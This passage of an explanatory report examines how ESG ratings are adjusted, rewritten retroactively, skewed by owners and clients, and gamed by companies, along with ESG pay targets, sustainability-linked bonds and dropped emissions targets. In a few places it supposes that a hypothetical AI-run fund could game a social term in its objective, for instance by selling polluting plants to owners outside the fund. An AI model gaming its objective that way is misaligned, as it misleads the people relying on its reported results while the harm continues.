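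MSCI also published the distribution of its scores for 9,052 companies in April 2026. The distribution is fairly smooth, apart from spikes at 0 and 10 that the formula produces automatically. This is good evidence that scores don't bunch at the thresholds now. But MSCI had introduced its new model only weeks earlier, and the study ends in 2022. A better test would be the same chart after committees have spent a few years reviewing scores under the new model. MSCI also says that where "historical patterns occurred", it found them and dealt with them through published updates, which comes close to accepting that the bunching was real.

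Finally, MSCI says that its committees step in only in limited, defined cases, that it discloses their adjustments, and that clients can see the scores from before adjustment. If so, a client could settle the argument about the reconstruction by comparing the two sets of scores, but that wouldn't show whether a committee adjusted a score because of the company's conduct or because of the letter rating it would produce. MSCI also says that it changes at least 25% of ratings a year, and that this is inconsistent with systematic suppression. The study's own figure is 24.3%, so the two sides mainly disagree about what the rate would have been without the committees.

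### Rewritten histories

A rater can also change the scores it gave years ago. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared two downloads of Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017, one from September 2018 and one from September 2020. Between the two downloads, in April 2020, Refinitiv changed its method and applied the new one to past years too. The median overall score was 18% lower in the later download, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the scores in the top tenth of one version were also in the top tenth of the other.

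Under one of the new rules, Refinitiv gave a company 0 for each yes-or-no question it left blank, to encourage disclosure. It had previously given 0.5, as the benefit of the doubt. Suppose Tarn Mill had earned full marks on ten yes-or-no questions in 2013 and left another ten blank. Its 2013 average on all twenty would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.50 in 2020. Refinitiv also introduced separate weights for each industry.

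The rewriting changed the apparent link between companies' ratings and their stock returns. In the original data, a company's combined environmental and social score had no detectable link with its later returns. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with later returns 0.94 percentage points higher a year. No investor could have earned that by following the ratings, because the rewritten scores did not exist at the time. In the rewriting, companies whose shares had done well in a given year also tended to receive better environmental and social scores for that year.

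Berg and colleagues argue that Refinitiv had a commercial reason to strengthen the link between its scores and returns, since investors choose between raters partly by how well their scores predict returns. They tested two rival explanations for later, smaller changes and found little support for either. The changes were unrelated to newly reported controversies, and they did not consistently move Refinitiv's scores closer to or further from its competitors' scores.

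Still, the pattern could be unintentional. Someone choosing industry weights in 2020 would have some idea which issues mattered between 2011 and 2017, and could easily favour the winners by accident. According to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, a spokesperson rejected the study's allegations. Whatever the motive, the rewritten scores are not evidence that investors could have used the ratings to predict returns.

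The changes continued after 2020. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, even though the method stayed the same and the underlying data changed for only 6% of company-years. Most of these changes were probably small, because Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks and correcting one company's figures can shift many others slightly. Over those six weeks, at least 98% of the companies in each top or bottom group stayed there. But a few companies' scores changed a lot. The mining company Petropavlovsk's average score for 2011 to 2016 fell from 30.8 to 6.9, which the researchers give as an example of what happens when a rater deletes underlying data. Refinitiv had told subscribers that February that scores more than five years old were final.

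Some revisions to past data improve it. Between November 2019 and February 2021, Refinitiv's recorded total of direct carbon emissions for the same companies and years rose by 27%, from 24.4 to 31.0 billion tonnes, mostly because Refinitiv had filled in missing figures. But people who use the revised data later can't tell what anyone knew at the time. In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling "point-in-time" data, which preserve the scores as they stood on each date. Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova (2025), in *Is ESG a Sideshow?*, found that researchers who used a standard ratings product instead of such data might falsely conclude that higher ESG ratings lead companies to accumulate assets.

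### Shared owners and paying clients

Some score changes follow changes in who owns the rater. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied the rater KLD and its "sister firms", companies that share a large shareholder with KLD. Sister firms tended to get higher ratings. When a change in KLD's ownership made a company a sister firm, KLD's rating of it rose afterwards, but other raters' scores for it did not change. If the company had improved, the other raters should have noticed at least some of the improvement.

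The shareholder has a motive, because better-rated holdings can attract more money to its funds and so increase its fees. The effect was stronger when the shareholder owned more of the rater. Sister firms that began with raised ratings later had worse ESG records. Mirova's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, an asset manager's summary of the study, adds that the inflation was concentrated in issues with little financial importance.

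This doesn't prove that anyone put pressure on an analyst. Tang and colleagues found modest evidence that information also passes through the shared owner, so a sister firm may know better what KLD rewards. They don't claim to know which mechanism was at work, and they studied one rater over a fairly short period. The finding is still uncomfortable for the AI fund, because if the fund owned the rater as well as most companies, nearly every company would be a sister firm.

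Business ties to clients can affect scores, as ownership can. Moody's and S&P, which earn money from companies that pay for credit ratings, bought the ESG raters Vigeo Eiris and RobecoSAM respectively. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) found that after the purchases, those raters gave higher ESG ratings to the parent company's existing credit-rating clients. Kellogg School of Management (2024) puts the increase at about 17% of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual gap between raters. But the increase always favours the same companies, and it was larger for clients that did more business with the parent.

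Selling indexes may create a similar problem. Mirova's *ESG Ratings of ESG Index Providers* summarises a study in which raters with a strong stake in ESG indexes inflated ratings. In that study, stock returns helped to predict the scores of those raters only. An index of stocks that have recently done well is presumably easier to sell.

### What earned an upgrade, and what it did for funds

Even when a rater changes a score because of something the company did, the action may have little to do with the harm the company causes. In 2021, journalists at Bloomberg read MSCI's reports on 155 upgrades it gave to large American companies in the S&P 500 between January 2020 and June 2021. Bloomberg's *How to get an ESG rating upgrade* lists reasons that MSCI gave at least once, including an annual employee survey, a business ethics policy and a plan to protect whistleblowers. MSCI cited an absolute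 cut in emissions as a key factor in only one of the 155 upgrades. Environmental factors made up 26% of all the factors cited, and most of those concerned whether the company had enough water for its own operations.

The list does include changes in conduct, such as reducing staff turnover and removing toxic chemicals from products. Bloomberg counted the reasons MSCI gave and did not check whether a new policy changed anything. Bloomberg's parent company also sells ESG ratings. But the count fits MSCI's focus on financial materiality.

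Until 2023, a company's upgrade could also count twice for the funds that owned it. It raised the average score of the fund's holdings, and MSCI added an "adjustment factor" based partly on how much the fund had invested in companies with improving ratings. For example, a hypothetical fund whose holdings averaged 8.2 would be an AA, but an adjustment of 0.4 would lift it to 8.6, just inside the AAA band. Funds got this extra credit even for companies whose ratings had risen only because of a new formula.

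The factor raised the scores of nearly two-thirds of the funds MSCI covered, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG downgrades show complicated nature of sustainability ratings* (2023). When MSCI announced it would drop the factor, about 31,000 funds faced lower scores. About 20% of funds had a AAA rating, and nearly all of them were to lose it. The share rated AA was to fall from about a third to just over 22%. MSCI's head of ESG fund research wrote that "the goal posts are shifting, rather than any funds becoming worse". By the same reasoning, many of those funds had not been especially good before, and a saver who had picked one for its AAA rating had relied partly on a bonus that MSCI came to consider too generous.

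### No default to prove a rating wrong

Credit raters arguably have worse conflicts of interest than ESG raters, because the companies they rate pay them. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, which should make ESG raters less eager to please the companies. But investors want things other than accuracy, such as fewer forced trades and scores that seem to predict returns.

Credit raters know that defaults will test their ratings, though the test can come too late, as it did in 2008. ESG raters face no comparable test. When a company with an AAA ESG rating has a fatal accident, the rater can reply that the company was still better than its peers, or that safety was only one of several criteria. An ESG rater that changes a score to suit its clients or owners therefore runs little risk that events will expose it.

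Failures are easier to detect in narrower scores. If companies with high safety scores go on to injure as many workers as companies with low ones, the safety score has failed, and people can see this without agreeing on how much safety should count relative to water or governance.

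## Can a firm raise its rating without changing what it does?

Companies can also raise their own scores, as Tarn Mill did with its new safety policy. It is difficult to show that real companies do this, because good data on conduct are hard to get.

### Scores that rise with their weights

*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) examines how companies respond when a rater gives a criterion more weight. Companies that care about their ratings can be expected to try to improve on that criterion. The speed of the improvement helps show whether a company has changed what it does, because it can write a policy on money laundering in a week but needs longer to cut staff turnover.

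The study used Sustainalytics' monthly data from August 2009 to September 2019, just before the rater changed its method. Under the old method, Sustainalytics gave a company a raw score from 0 to 100 on each criterion, with higher scores being better, and the company's rating was the weighted sum of those scores. The sample covers 300 companies and 163 criteria, of which Sustainalytics applied about 63 to a typical company. It contains nearly 1.8 million observations, each one company's score on one criterion in one month.

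Sustainalytics raised a weight in about 27,700 of these cases. On average the weight rose from 1.54% to 1.98%, and in the same month the raw score rose from 46.2 to 47.2. When Sustainalytics lowered a weight, scores showed no similar jump and continued to rise gradually.

Other things could have happened in the same months, so the researchers ran a regression with three sets of fixed effects. A fixed effect removes whatever a group of observations has in common. Take Tarn Mill's score for its human rights policy in March 2014:

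- company-criterion effects remove the mill's usual score on human rights policy
- company-month effects remove anything that lifted all of the mill's scores that March, such as a new sustainability report
- criterion-month effects remove anything that lifted every company's human rights score that March, such as a public scandal

The remaining test is whether scores rose more where weights rose more. The criterion-month effects remove any weight increase that applied equally to every company, so the result depends on Sustainalytics raising a weight for some companies and not others, presumably because it weighted criteria differently by industry.

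Each extra percentage point of weight was associated with an extra 0.90 points of raw score in the same month, about 14% of the typical score change of 6.56 points. The effect was clearest for environmental criteria and statistically indistinguishable from zero for governance. It was positive in ten of the 11 calendar years but statistically significant in only five. The most common estimate for a single industry was close to zero, so some industries must have responded much more than others.

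One extra point on a criterion with a 2% weight adds only 0.02 points to the average company's overall rating out of 100. But the most common raw scores are 0 and 100, so an average gain of one point could mean that one company in a hundred went from 0 to 100, which would raise its overall rating by two points, while the other companies' scores stayed the same.

### What else could move a score in the same month

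The companies may really have improved. The speed of the score increases makes this unlikely for anything that involves machinery or hiring, though some companies may have known about the new weights in advance. Scores were already a little more likely to rise in the month before their weight increased.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia checked for real improvement using data from RepRisk, which collects news reports of harmful incidents involving companies. They isolated the part of the raw scores that the weights alone could predict and tested whether it was associated with fewer incidents over the next 12 months. It was not, even when they counted severe or widely reported incidents more heavily.

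They ran a similar test with the Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their releases of listed chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They found almost no link with what companies released, recycled or treated in the same year or the next two. The one exception was a slight drop, of at most 0.005 standard deviations, in the waste companies treated and transferred off site two years later.

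These checks are weaker than they look. RepRisk counts every environmental incident at a company, and the toxic releases cover all its factories, but the study tracks a change of about one point in one of some twenty environmental criteria. A real improvement of that size would hardly show up in either measure. The part of a score that the weight predicts is also just the weight on a different scale, so the tests really measure whether companies behave better when a criterion has a higher weight. The timing is better evidence against real improvement than either check.

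Sustainalytics may also have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed that criterion's weight. Scores did become more volatile when weights rose, as you would expect if the scoring had changed. Cornaggia and Cornaggia reply that a change in scoring doesn't explain why scores went up rather than down.

Scores on yes-or-no criteria might rise simply because analysts check more carefully. Suppose Tarn Mill has had a human rights policy for years, but scores 0 because the analyst never opened the web page it is on. Once the criterion matters more, the analyst looks harder, finds the policy and gives the mill 100. A more careful check can find a missed policy, but will rarely remove one already counted. The study's fixed effects control for any new scoring practice that applied to every company, but not for one that applied to a single industry. The study rules out the other rival explanations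 better than this one.

There is fairly good evidence that Sustainalytics did not make a habit of adjusting its criteria to please companies. If it had been giving more weight to criteria on which companies were already improving, scores on those criteria would have climbed well before the weights did, and they mostly didn't. A rater that wanted to please companies would also drop the criteria they did badly on, but the average score on a dropped criterion was 61.5, compared with 47.6 on a new one.

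Cornaggia and Cornaggia favour the explanation that companies persuade the rater to raise their scores, which the researchers call ratings management. Before publishing a rating, Sustainalytics sends the company a draft and asks for comments. Its head of ESG research, Simon MacMahon, has written that people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view". The effect was largest for criteria about preparedness, many of which a company can meet by writing a policy. It was also generally larger for companies with more European sales or more shares held by ESG funds, though the researchers call the pattern for ESG funds "not stark".

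The study has no record of these conversations, and some of them may have been innocent. A company that points out a policy the analyst missed is correcting an error, while one that writes a two-page policy because the weight has just gone up is gaming the rating. The study makes a good case that scores rose without any change in conduct that month, but it can't show how much of the rise was gaming, because the scores would look the same in both cases.

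### Promises and results

Ratings that reward policies could still reflect conduct if companies with more policies also behave better. Bams and van der Kroft tested this in *Tilting the Wrong Firms?* (2022), using Refinitiv's data on 7,232 companies from 2003 to 2020. They divided 169 measures into promises (reporting, policies, activities and targets) and realised performance (controversies and measured results, such as emissions and injury rates).

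They then ranked companies within each industry and year without choosing weights. Tarn Mill beats a rival if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. If Tarn Mill has fewer injuries but uses more water, neither beats the other. A company's score is the number of companies it beats minus the number that beat it, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

Refinitiv ratings were about 0.33 standard deviations higher for companies that scored one standard deviation higher on promises, but 0.05 standard deviations lower for companies that scored one standard deviation higher on realised performance. MSCI and FTSE ratings also rose with promises but had almost no link to realised performance. Bams and van der Kroft describe all three ratings as "inversely related" to performance, though "unrelated" would be more accurate for MSCI and FTSE.

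The researchers also compared companies' performance with their promises from up to 15 years earlier. Bigger promises mostly went with slightly worse performance, although promises from the most recent five years went with slightly lower greenhouse gas emissions.

The way they divided the measures into promises and realised performance is open to criticism. They count safety training, day care for employees' children and flexible working hours as promises, because such activities are often cheap and the data record them only as yes or no. But a company that runs a nursery is doing something for its workers, and they count winning a corporate responsibility award as realised performance. However, companies' activity scores had a correlation of 0.70 with their policy scores, which gives some support to grouping activities with policies in these data.

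Missing data may be a bigger problem. If Refinitiv had no information about a controversy, the researchers assumed there had been none, so a company that journalists ignore looks clean. Large companies attract more reporters and probably publish more policies, which could make promises look worse than they are. The researchers adjusted for size but accept that they can't remove this bias completely.

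Companies also report many of the measured results themselves. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites Cohen and colleagues (2025), who found that American public companies widely misstate their carbon emissions.

In a later version of their paper, *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2026) compared their scores with EPA records for American heavy manufacturers. Companies with better performance scores released fewer toxic chemicals and paid fewer fines, while scores for promises had no link with toxic releases. This suggests that the division between performance and promises is roughly right, at least for pollution.

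### The top-rated tenth

In their 2022 paper, Bams and van der Kroft compared the top-rated 10% of companies in each industry with a benchmark of all companies outside tobacco, gambling, firearms and nuclear power. They report that in the following year, the top-rated companies had 217% more controversies, 77% worse labour conditions and 40% higher emissions than the benchmark.

The figures for emissions and labour conditions are averages of very different results:

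| Measure | Top-rated tenth against the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, relative to assets | −34% |
| Nitrogen oxides, relative to assets | +41% |
| Volatile organic compounds or fine particles (yes or no) | +111% |
| **Average for emissions** | **+40%** |
| Strikes (yes or no) | +209% |
| Accidents, relative to assets | +25% |
| Deaths, relative to assets | −4% |
| **Average for labour conditions** | **+77%** |

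The top-rated companies emitted about a third less carbon dioxide for their size. The average is positive mainly because of a yes-or-no marker for volatile compounds and particles. This marker doesn't measure how much a company emits, and it may partly reflect which companies report these emissions at all. The differences in nitrogen oxides, accidents and deaths were small enough to be due to chance.

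Strikes and controversies are also yes-or-no measures, not scaled for company size. A company with 200,000 employees is more likely to have a strike somewhere in a given year than one with 2,000, even if both treat their employees equally well. If the top-rated tenth includes more large companies, as seems likely, size explains some of the 217%.

The study found no sign that top-rated companies have fewer controversies, but it doesn't show that they pollute more. The researchers recommend choosing companies by realised performance instead of by rating. The portfolio they built that way had far fewer controversies, but it emitted 27% more carbon dioxide relative to assets than the market, though this could also be chance.

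### Does promising pay?

Bams and van der Kroft also tried to show that companies gain financially from inflated ratings. In 2014 the European Union adopted a directive that required large companies to report more about their social and environmental record, but not to improve it. Switzerland is outside the EU, so they compared German and Austrian companies with Swiss ones before and after the directive. They found that the directive lowered the cost of capital, the return that a company's investors and lenders demand, by 0.68 to 0.81 percentage points. In a later draft, Bams and van der Kroft (2023) moved the starting date to 2017, when the directive took effect, and the estimated reduction rose to between 0.95 and 1.03 points.

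The detailed results in the 2022 paper make this less convincing. The German and Austrian companies' cost of capital rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points in 2014, while the Swiss companies' rose by about 0.9. The estimate is therefore right only if the German and Austrian figure would have risen as much as the Swiss one without the directive. Investors also tend to accept a lower return from companies they know more about, so better information could explain the gap without any inflated ratings.

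Even a perfect version of this test would show only what investors charge companies, not whether the companies changed their conduct. The 2023 draft summarises a more relevant study of the same directive by Fiechter and colleagues (2022). They found that the directive raised companies' Refinitiv ratings and led them to make more promises of several kinds, but found only weak evidence that their measured results improved.

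### The same researchers change their minds

Van der Kroft and Bams published their original argument in a Dutch journal as *ESG-ratings leiden niet tot maatschappelijk verantwoorder beleggen* (2022). The full paper was still a working paper in February 2026, and its conclusion had changed.

The 2026 version covers 9,130 companies up to 2022 and calls promises "aspirations". It confirms that ratings mostly reflect these promises. Companies with policies and targets on carbon emissions had ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale, depending on the rater. Actual emissions made no detectable difference to ratings from MSCI, FTSE or Sustainalytics. At S&P, cutting emissions by 1% added 0.00021 points, so halving them would add about 0.015.

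But companies now seemed to keep some of their promises. Promises made in the previous four years were associated with better performance, particularly on green investment and to a lesser extent on carbon emissions. The researchers found little sign of this link for business ethics, labour practices, customer welfare or privacy. Overall, they see "genuine improvements in sustainability rather than greenwashing". The test of the European directive and the figures for the top-rated tenth no longer appear in the main text.

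The new version has more data and makes a different comparison. In 2022 the researchers compared companies with others in the same country, while in 2026 they compared each company with itself over time. Both results could be right. Companies with bad records may promise the most, because they are under the most pressure, and then improve a little. If so, a high rating would often belong to a company that is worse than its peers but improving.

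The more optimistic result is open to doubt. The link was strongest for the newest promises and weaker for older ones, which Bams and van der Kroft take as a sign that companies have only recently started to deliver. But they also argue that promises take years to carry out, and if so, older promises should predict performance better than new ones. The same pattern could appear if companies tend to adopt policies and start reporting good results at about the same time.

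### Selling the dirty plant

A company can also improve its measured results by selling its polluting plants. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 sales of such plants in the United States between 2000 and 2020. They tracked individual plants, so they could see what happened to the pollution after the seller stopped reporting it.

Companies were more likely to sell the plants that polluted most. Bad environmental news raised the chance that a company would sell a polluting plant by 1.3 percentage points, nearly doubling it. The news had no such effect on sales of non-polluting assets.

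The buyers faced less pressure over the environment than the sellers. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies, 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating, and 5.8 points more likely to have their headquarters in a Republican-voting county, where the researchers assume environmental pressure is weaker. These differences are modest. The buyers also had a lower risk of default than the sellers, so they were generally not failing companies that could escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy.

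Duchin and colleagues then used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare each chemical at the sold plants with the same chemical at plants that did not change hands. Pollution did not fall after a sale, whether measured by total releases, releases relative to production, or releases weighted by toxicity. The new owners didn't recycle or treat more of the waste. Pollution also did not fall at the buyers' and sellers' other plants, so the two companies' combined total stayed about the same.

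The study rules out a large average fall in releases, since the researchers calculate that they could have detected a change of about 2% to 3% of a standard deviation. But it might have missed a change that would be noticeable at an ordinary plant, because a few plants release far more than the rest, which makes the standard deviation large. The average release of a chemical was 16,893 pounds a year, while the median was only 483.

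After the sale, the seller's ESG rating rose by about 22% of a standard deviation, and its environmental score rose by 27%. Sellers talked more about their environmental policies in calls with investors, and the EPA became less likely to take action against them. None of this happened after companies sold non-polluting assets.

The higher rating is correct, because the seller does own fewer polluting assets. But an investor who buys the seller's shares because of the new rating hasn't helped to reduce pollution. Whether a particular sale is gaming depends on the company's motive, which the researchers can only infer. The timing of the sales after bad news and the companies' talk of sustainability afterwards suggest that companies often sold partly to look better.

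### Pollution that moves to a supplier

Buyers were often companies that already had a supply relationship or joint venture with the seller, and the two often did further business after the sale. Some sellers therefore probably kept using what the plant made.

Suppose Tarn Mill releases 100 tonnes of chemicals into a river each year, 80 of them from its pulp line. It sells the line to a private company next door and buys the pulp back. The mill's reported releases fall by 80%, but it still makes the same paper and the river still receives 100 tonnes a year.

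A company can get the same result without selling anything, by shutting down a polluting process and buying the part from a supplier. Duchin and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they recommend that raters count pollution from a company's suppliers and partners as well as its own. That would remove the benefit of moving pollution to a supplier, if the data were good. Private suppliers often publish little, so raters might have to rely on estimates or on what the rated company says about them.

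Counting suppliers' pollution would also give companies a new way to raise their scores. Bams and van der Kroft (2026) found that companies are more likely to keep promises to switch to cleaner suppliers than promises to make their existing suppliers cleaner. If Tarn Mill switches to a clean pulp maker, and that pulp maker's former customers move to Tarn Mill's old, dirtier supplier, total pollution stays the same.

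The AI fund would have some protection against this. If its objective counted total pollution across everything it owned, it would gain nothing by moving a plant from one of its companies to another. It could still gain by selling the plant to an owner outside the fund, perhaps in another country, and then buying what the plant produces.

### When higher scores do go with better conduct

Some research finds that ratings contain information about later conduct. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite Serafeim and Yoon (2022), who found that the consensus of several raters predicts ESG news about a company. Individual raters' scores did not always predict it, particularly when raters disagreed. That would make sense if averaging removes some of the noise in each rating. Part of the link may be persistence, since a company with a bad reputation one year often makes bad news again the next.

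Some evidence also links promises to real effort. In the EPA data that Bams and van der Kroft used for the 2026 version of their paper, heavy manufacturers that promised more also undertook more pollution-prevention activities, but their toxic releases were not lower. Perhaps the activities were too small to matter, or the companies that undertook them had the most pollution to deal with.

These findings can be reconciled with the others, because Serafeim and Yoon looked at the overall level of ratings, while Cornaggia and Cornaggia isolated the part that moves when a rater changes its weights. The level can reflect real differences between companies even if most sudden changes in ratings reflect only paperwork. Cornaggia and Cornaggia also looked for results within two years at most, which may be too soon to see the effect of a change such as replacing a furnace.

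Results also differ by subject. A company can fairly quickly keep a promise to spend more on green projects, but cutting emissions may mean waiting for old equipment to wear out. Companies showed little follow-through on labour practices and business ethics, even in the more optimistic 2026 paper.

An investor who wants to judge how companies behave should therefore trust a recent upgrade less than a rating gap between two companies that has lasted for years and that several raters agree on.

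## What happens when money or careers depend on a social or environmental measure?

A better ESG rating helps a company only indirectly, by making its shares more attractive to some investors. Some contracts and regulations make, for example, an executive's bonus, the interest on a bond or an official's promotion depend directly on a stated number. These arrangements are the closest precedents for a social term in the AI fund's objective, because the fund's manager would also gain from every improvement in a stated number. The people who gain often also set the target or do the measuring, and much of the gaming happens when they do.

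### Bonuses for ESG targets

*ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) examines the 2023 pay disclosures of every company in the S&P 500. At 315 of them, some executive pay depended on ESG goals such as injury rates, emissions or the share of women in management. The board sets these goals, and the company reports whether its executives met them. On average, ESG targets decided about 15% of a chief executive's annual bonus, or only about 2.5% of total pay.

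Companies met their ESG targets much more often than their financial ones:

| Result for the annual bonus | ESG targets (247 companies) | Financial targets (479 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded all | 188 (76%) | 212 (44%) |
| Missed some | 53 (21%) | 160 (33%) |
| Missed all | 6 (2%) | 107 (22%) |

A difference in the number of targets can't explain this, because a company with only one or two targets is more likely to meet them all but also more likely to miss them all. Another 57 companies had ESG targets in their annual bonus but disclosed too little for the researchers to classify the result, and these companies may have done worse.

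Boards may choose easy targets when they tie executives' bonuses to ESG goals. In fiscal 2022, a tenth of Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus at Microsoft depended on the board's opinion of his work on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board gave him 165% of that tenth, about $1.24 million. The next year it gave him 110%, partly for conducting layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees". WTW's *ESG metrics and executive pay* (2025) found that ESG goals paid notably more than financial ones in North American annual bonus plans, though not elsewhere, and that goals judged by opinion paid more than numerical ones.

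Boards can also change a numerical target. Cognizant, a technology company, lowered its 2022 gender diversity target from 17.5% to 17.2%, citing labour shortages. Boards can adjust financial measures too. The distiller Brown-Forman changed the period over which it compared its financial results with its peers', which raised the payout from 0% to 77%.

Executives seem to find targets harder to meet when someone outside the company defines the measure. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, 30 missed a safety target, typically for the injury rate that American companies must record under federal rules. That count is consistent with the claim, but it doesn't give the failure rate for safety targets. The number of misses may be high because safety targets are common, especially in energy and utilities.

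Badawi and Bartlett also found that companies that met all their ESG targets mostly did not go on to get better ESG ratings. The researchers read this as a further sign that the targets were easy, but it is weak evidence because ratings have little connection with measured conduct. Two of the three raters gave slightly higher scores to companies simply for having ESG bonuses, which looks like another case of raters giving credit for having a policy.

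Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, object to these bonuses even when executives earn them honestly. People rewarded for one measurable task tend to neglect their other tasks. If the head of Tarn Mill gets a bonus for reducing injuries, she has less reason to think about the river. They also object that outsiders can't check the bonuses. About half of the 97 large American companies they studied used ESG measures in 2020 pay packages, but only 27% of those disclosed how much weight the measures carried, and almost none published enough for an outsider to judge the result. Because chief executives have a lot of influence over their boards, a vague goal makes it easy to pay them more.

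It is hard to answer both objections at once, because a target precise enough to check, such as the injury rate, leaves a lot out, and nobody can check one as broad as "culture". Financial targets are narrow too. Ira Kay, who founded a pay consultancy, replies in the Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans* that boards include these goals because looking after workers and customers is essential to a company's survival. That would be a good reason to have the goals, but it doesn't explain why executives so rarely miss them.

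Some evidence links ESG pay to better conduct. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) studied such pay in many countries. According to the Stanford research summary *Feet to the Fire*, it found that companies that tied pay to climate goals later cut their emissions, with no effect on operating performance or share price. Companies that already planned to cut emissions may have been the most eager to adopt these bonuses, so the bonuses may not have caused the cuts. Because so little money is involved, the bonuses may work mainly as a public signal that the board is serious.

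### Bonds with a penalty for missing the target

The interest rate on a sustainability-linked bond usually rises if the borrower misses a stated target, an increase known as a step-up. In 2022 the Greek utility PPC missed a target on €775 million of these bonds, and its rate rose by 0.5 percentage points. S&P Global (2023) put the cost at about €4 million a year until 2026. Sustainability-linked loans work similarly. In a review by the law firm CMS, most of the bonds had penalties of 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and loans had smaller ones.

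The borrower in a sustainability-linked bond proposes the target and reports the result. The banks that arrange the bond could insist on a demanding target, but their "ultimate incentive is to please the issuer", according to GlobalCapital's *African states prepare sustainability-linked debt to win investors*. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit, judged that more than 80% of 768 bonds were not in line with global climate goals, according to InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working*. A target can be difficult for a steelmaker to meet and still be too weak for the climate, so this finding doesn't quite show that the targets were easy.

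The contracts also give borrowers ways to reduce or avoid the penalty. Ul Haq and Doumbia, in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, examine late target dates and call options, which let the borrower repay early. Suppose Tarn Mill borrows €100 million for ten years, with a step-up of 0.25 percentage points if it misses a water target at the end of year eight. Missing the target adds €250,000 in each of the last two years, or €500,000 in total, which averages 0.05% of the loan per year over the ten years. If the contract lets the mill repay at the end of year eight, and it can borrow elsewhere on similar terms, it may pay no penalty.

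Real contracts often look like this. IFC's *Making Sustainability-Linked Bonds More Impactful* reports that early repayment options are three times as common in these bonds as in corporate green bonds, and five times as common as in conventional ones. Risky borrowers often want that option anyway, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with avoiding penalties. But the option is also more common in bonds whose interest rate rises if the borrower misses the target than in sustainability-linked bonds whose incentives early repayment wouldn't affect. Borrowers also seem to set the first early repayment date close to the target date, and bonds with bigger penalties tend to have later target dates.

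Lefournier (2023) argues that investors don't demand better terms because a large step-up suits neither side. The borrower doesn't want to risk paying it, and according to the pensions magazine IPE, many responsible investors avoid these bonds because they don't want to profit from a company's failure. Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, in *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found that companies borrowed more cheaply when the bond had a penalty clause, but that the size of the penalty made no difference. If they are right, a borrower does best by including a small penalty, though Lefournier doesn't think there is a discount at all. Among the largest bonds, which cover half the market, the average step-up is only 0.25 percentage points, according to BloombergNEF's *Sustainability-linked bonds have long road to drive impact*.

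Still, companies do miss these targets. Enel, the Italian energy group that issued the first such bond in 2019, missed its target for emissions per unit of power. IPE reported that Enel's interest rate rose by 0.25 percentage points on ten bonds, worth about a third of the €29.5 billion it had issued. That adds roughly €25 million a year to its interest payments. The Swiss power producer Axpo missed two targets for renewable capacity. The Polish refiner Orlen, which had tied two bonds to its own ESG rating, also had to pay more.

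GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* argues that these failures disprove the idea that the targets are all easy. The failures do show that some targets aren't easy, but not that the penalties change what companies do, since a company can decide that a small penalty is cheaper than a new power station. When the Climate Bonds Initiative looked at 50 issuers, the targets were split fairly evenly between already met, on track and off track.

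### Emissions targets that disappear

A bond contract that includes a target sets a deadline, and investors have a reason to check the result because they receive more money if the borrower misses the target. Ordinary corporate emissions targets have neither protection. The company picks the target and the date, decides whether to report the result, and pays no contractual penalty for missing.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that expired in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) reported that they had achieved their targets and 88 (8.5%) reported that they had failed. The other 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning the target and never disclosed the outcome.

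Some of those 320 had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. But for targets on total emissions, the researchers could work out the result from the companies' published figures, and 63% of those companies would have missed their target. If that share held for all 320, about 28% of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, not 8.5%.

The failures drew little attention, and the media covered only three of the 88. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets.

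The researchers found no significant decline in share prices, press coverage or environmental ratings for companies that missed their targets, and no increase in shareholder proposals. Yet press coverage and environmental scores from MSCI and Asset4 had improved when the companies first announced the targets. With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small penalty. Even so, if a company expects credit for announcing a target and little trouble for missing it, it has no reason to announce only targets it can meet.

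Publicity might change this. Newspapers put the failures of Kraft Heinz and FedEx in their headlines, and the companies' shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to expectations over about two weeks. This is weak evidence, since there are only two cases and other news could have moved the shares. Both companies had also admitted failing, so the coverage ended up hurting companies that had been honest. Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, perhaps because companies there lose less by dropping a target than by missing it.

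The next major test of corporate climate targets is in 2030. According to *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026), 84% of S&P 500 companies had a climate target in 2025. Of those with a target for direct emissions, 58% reported that their emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021. They have a few years left, and some of the companies have grown, but most would miss their targets if current trends continued.

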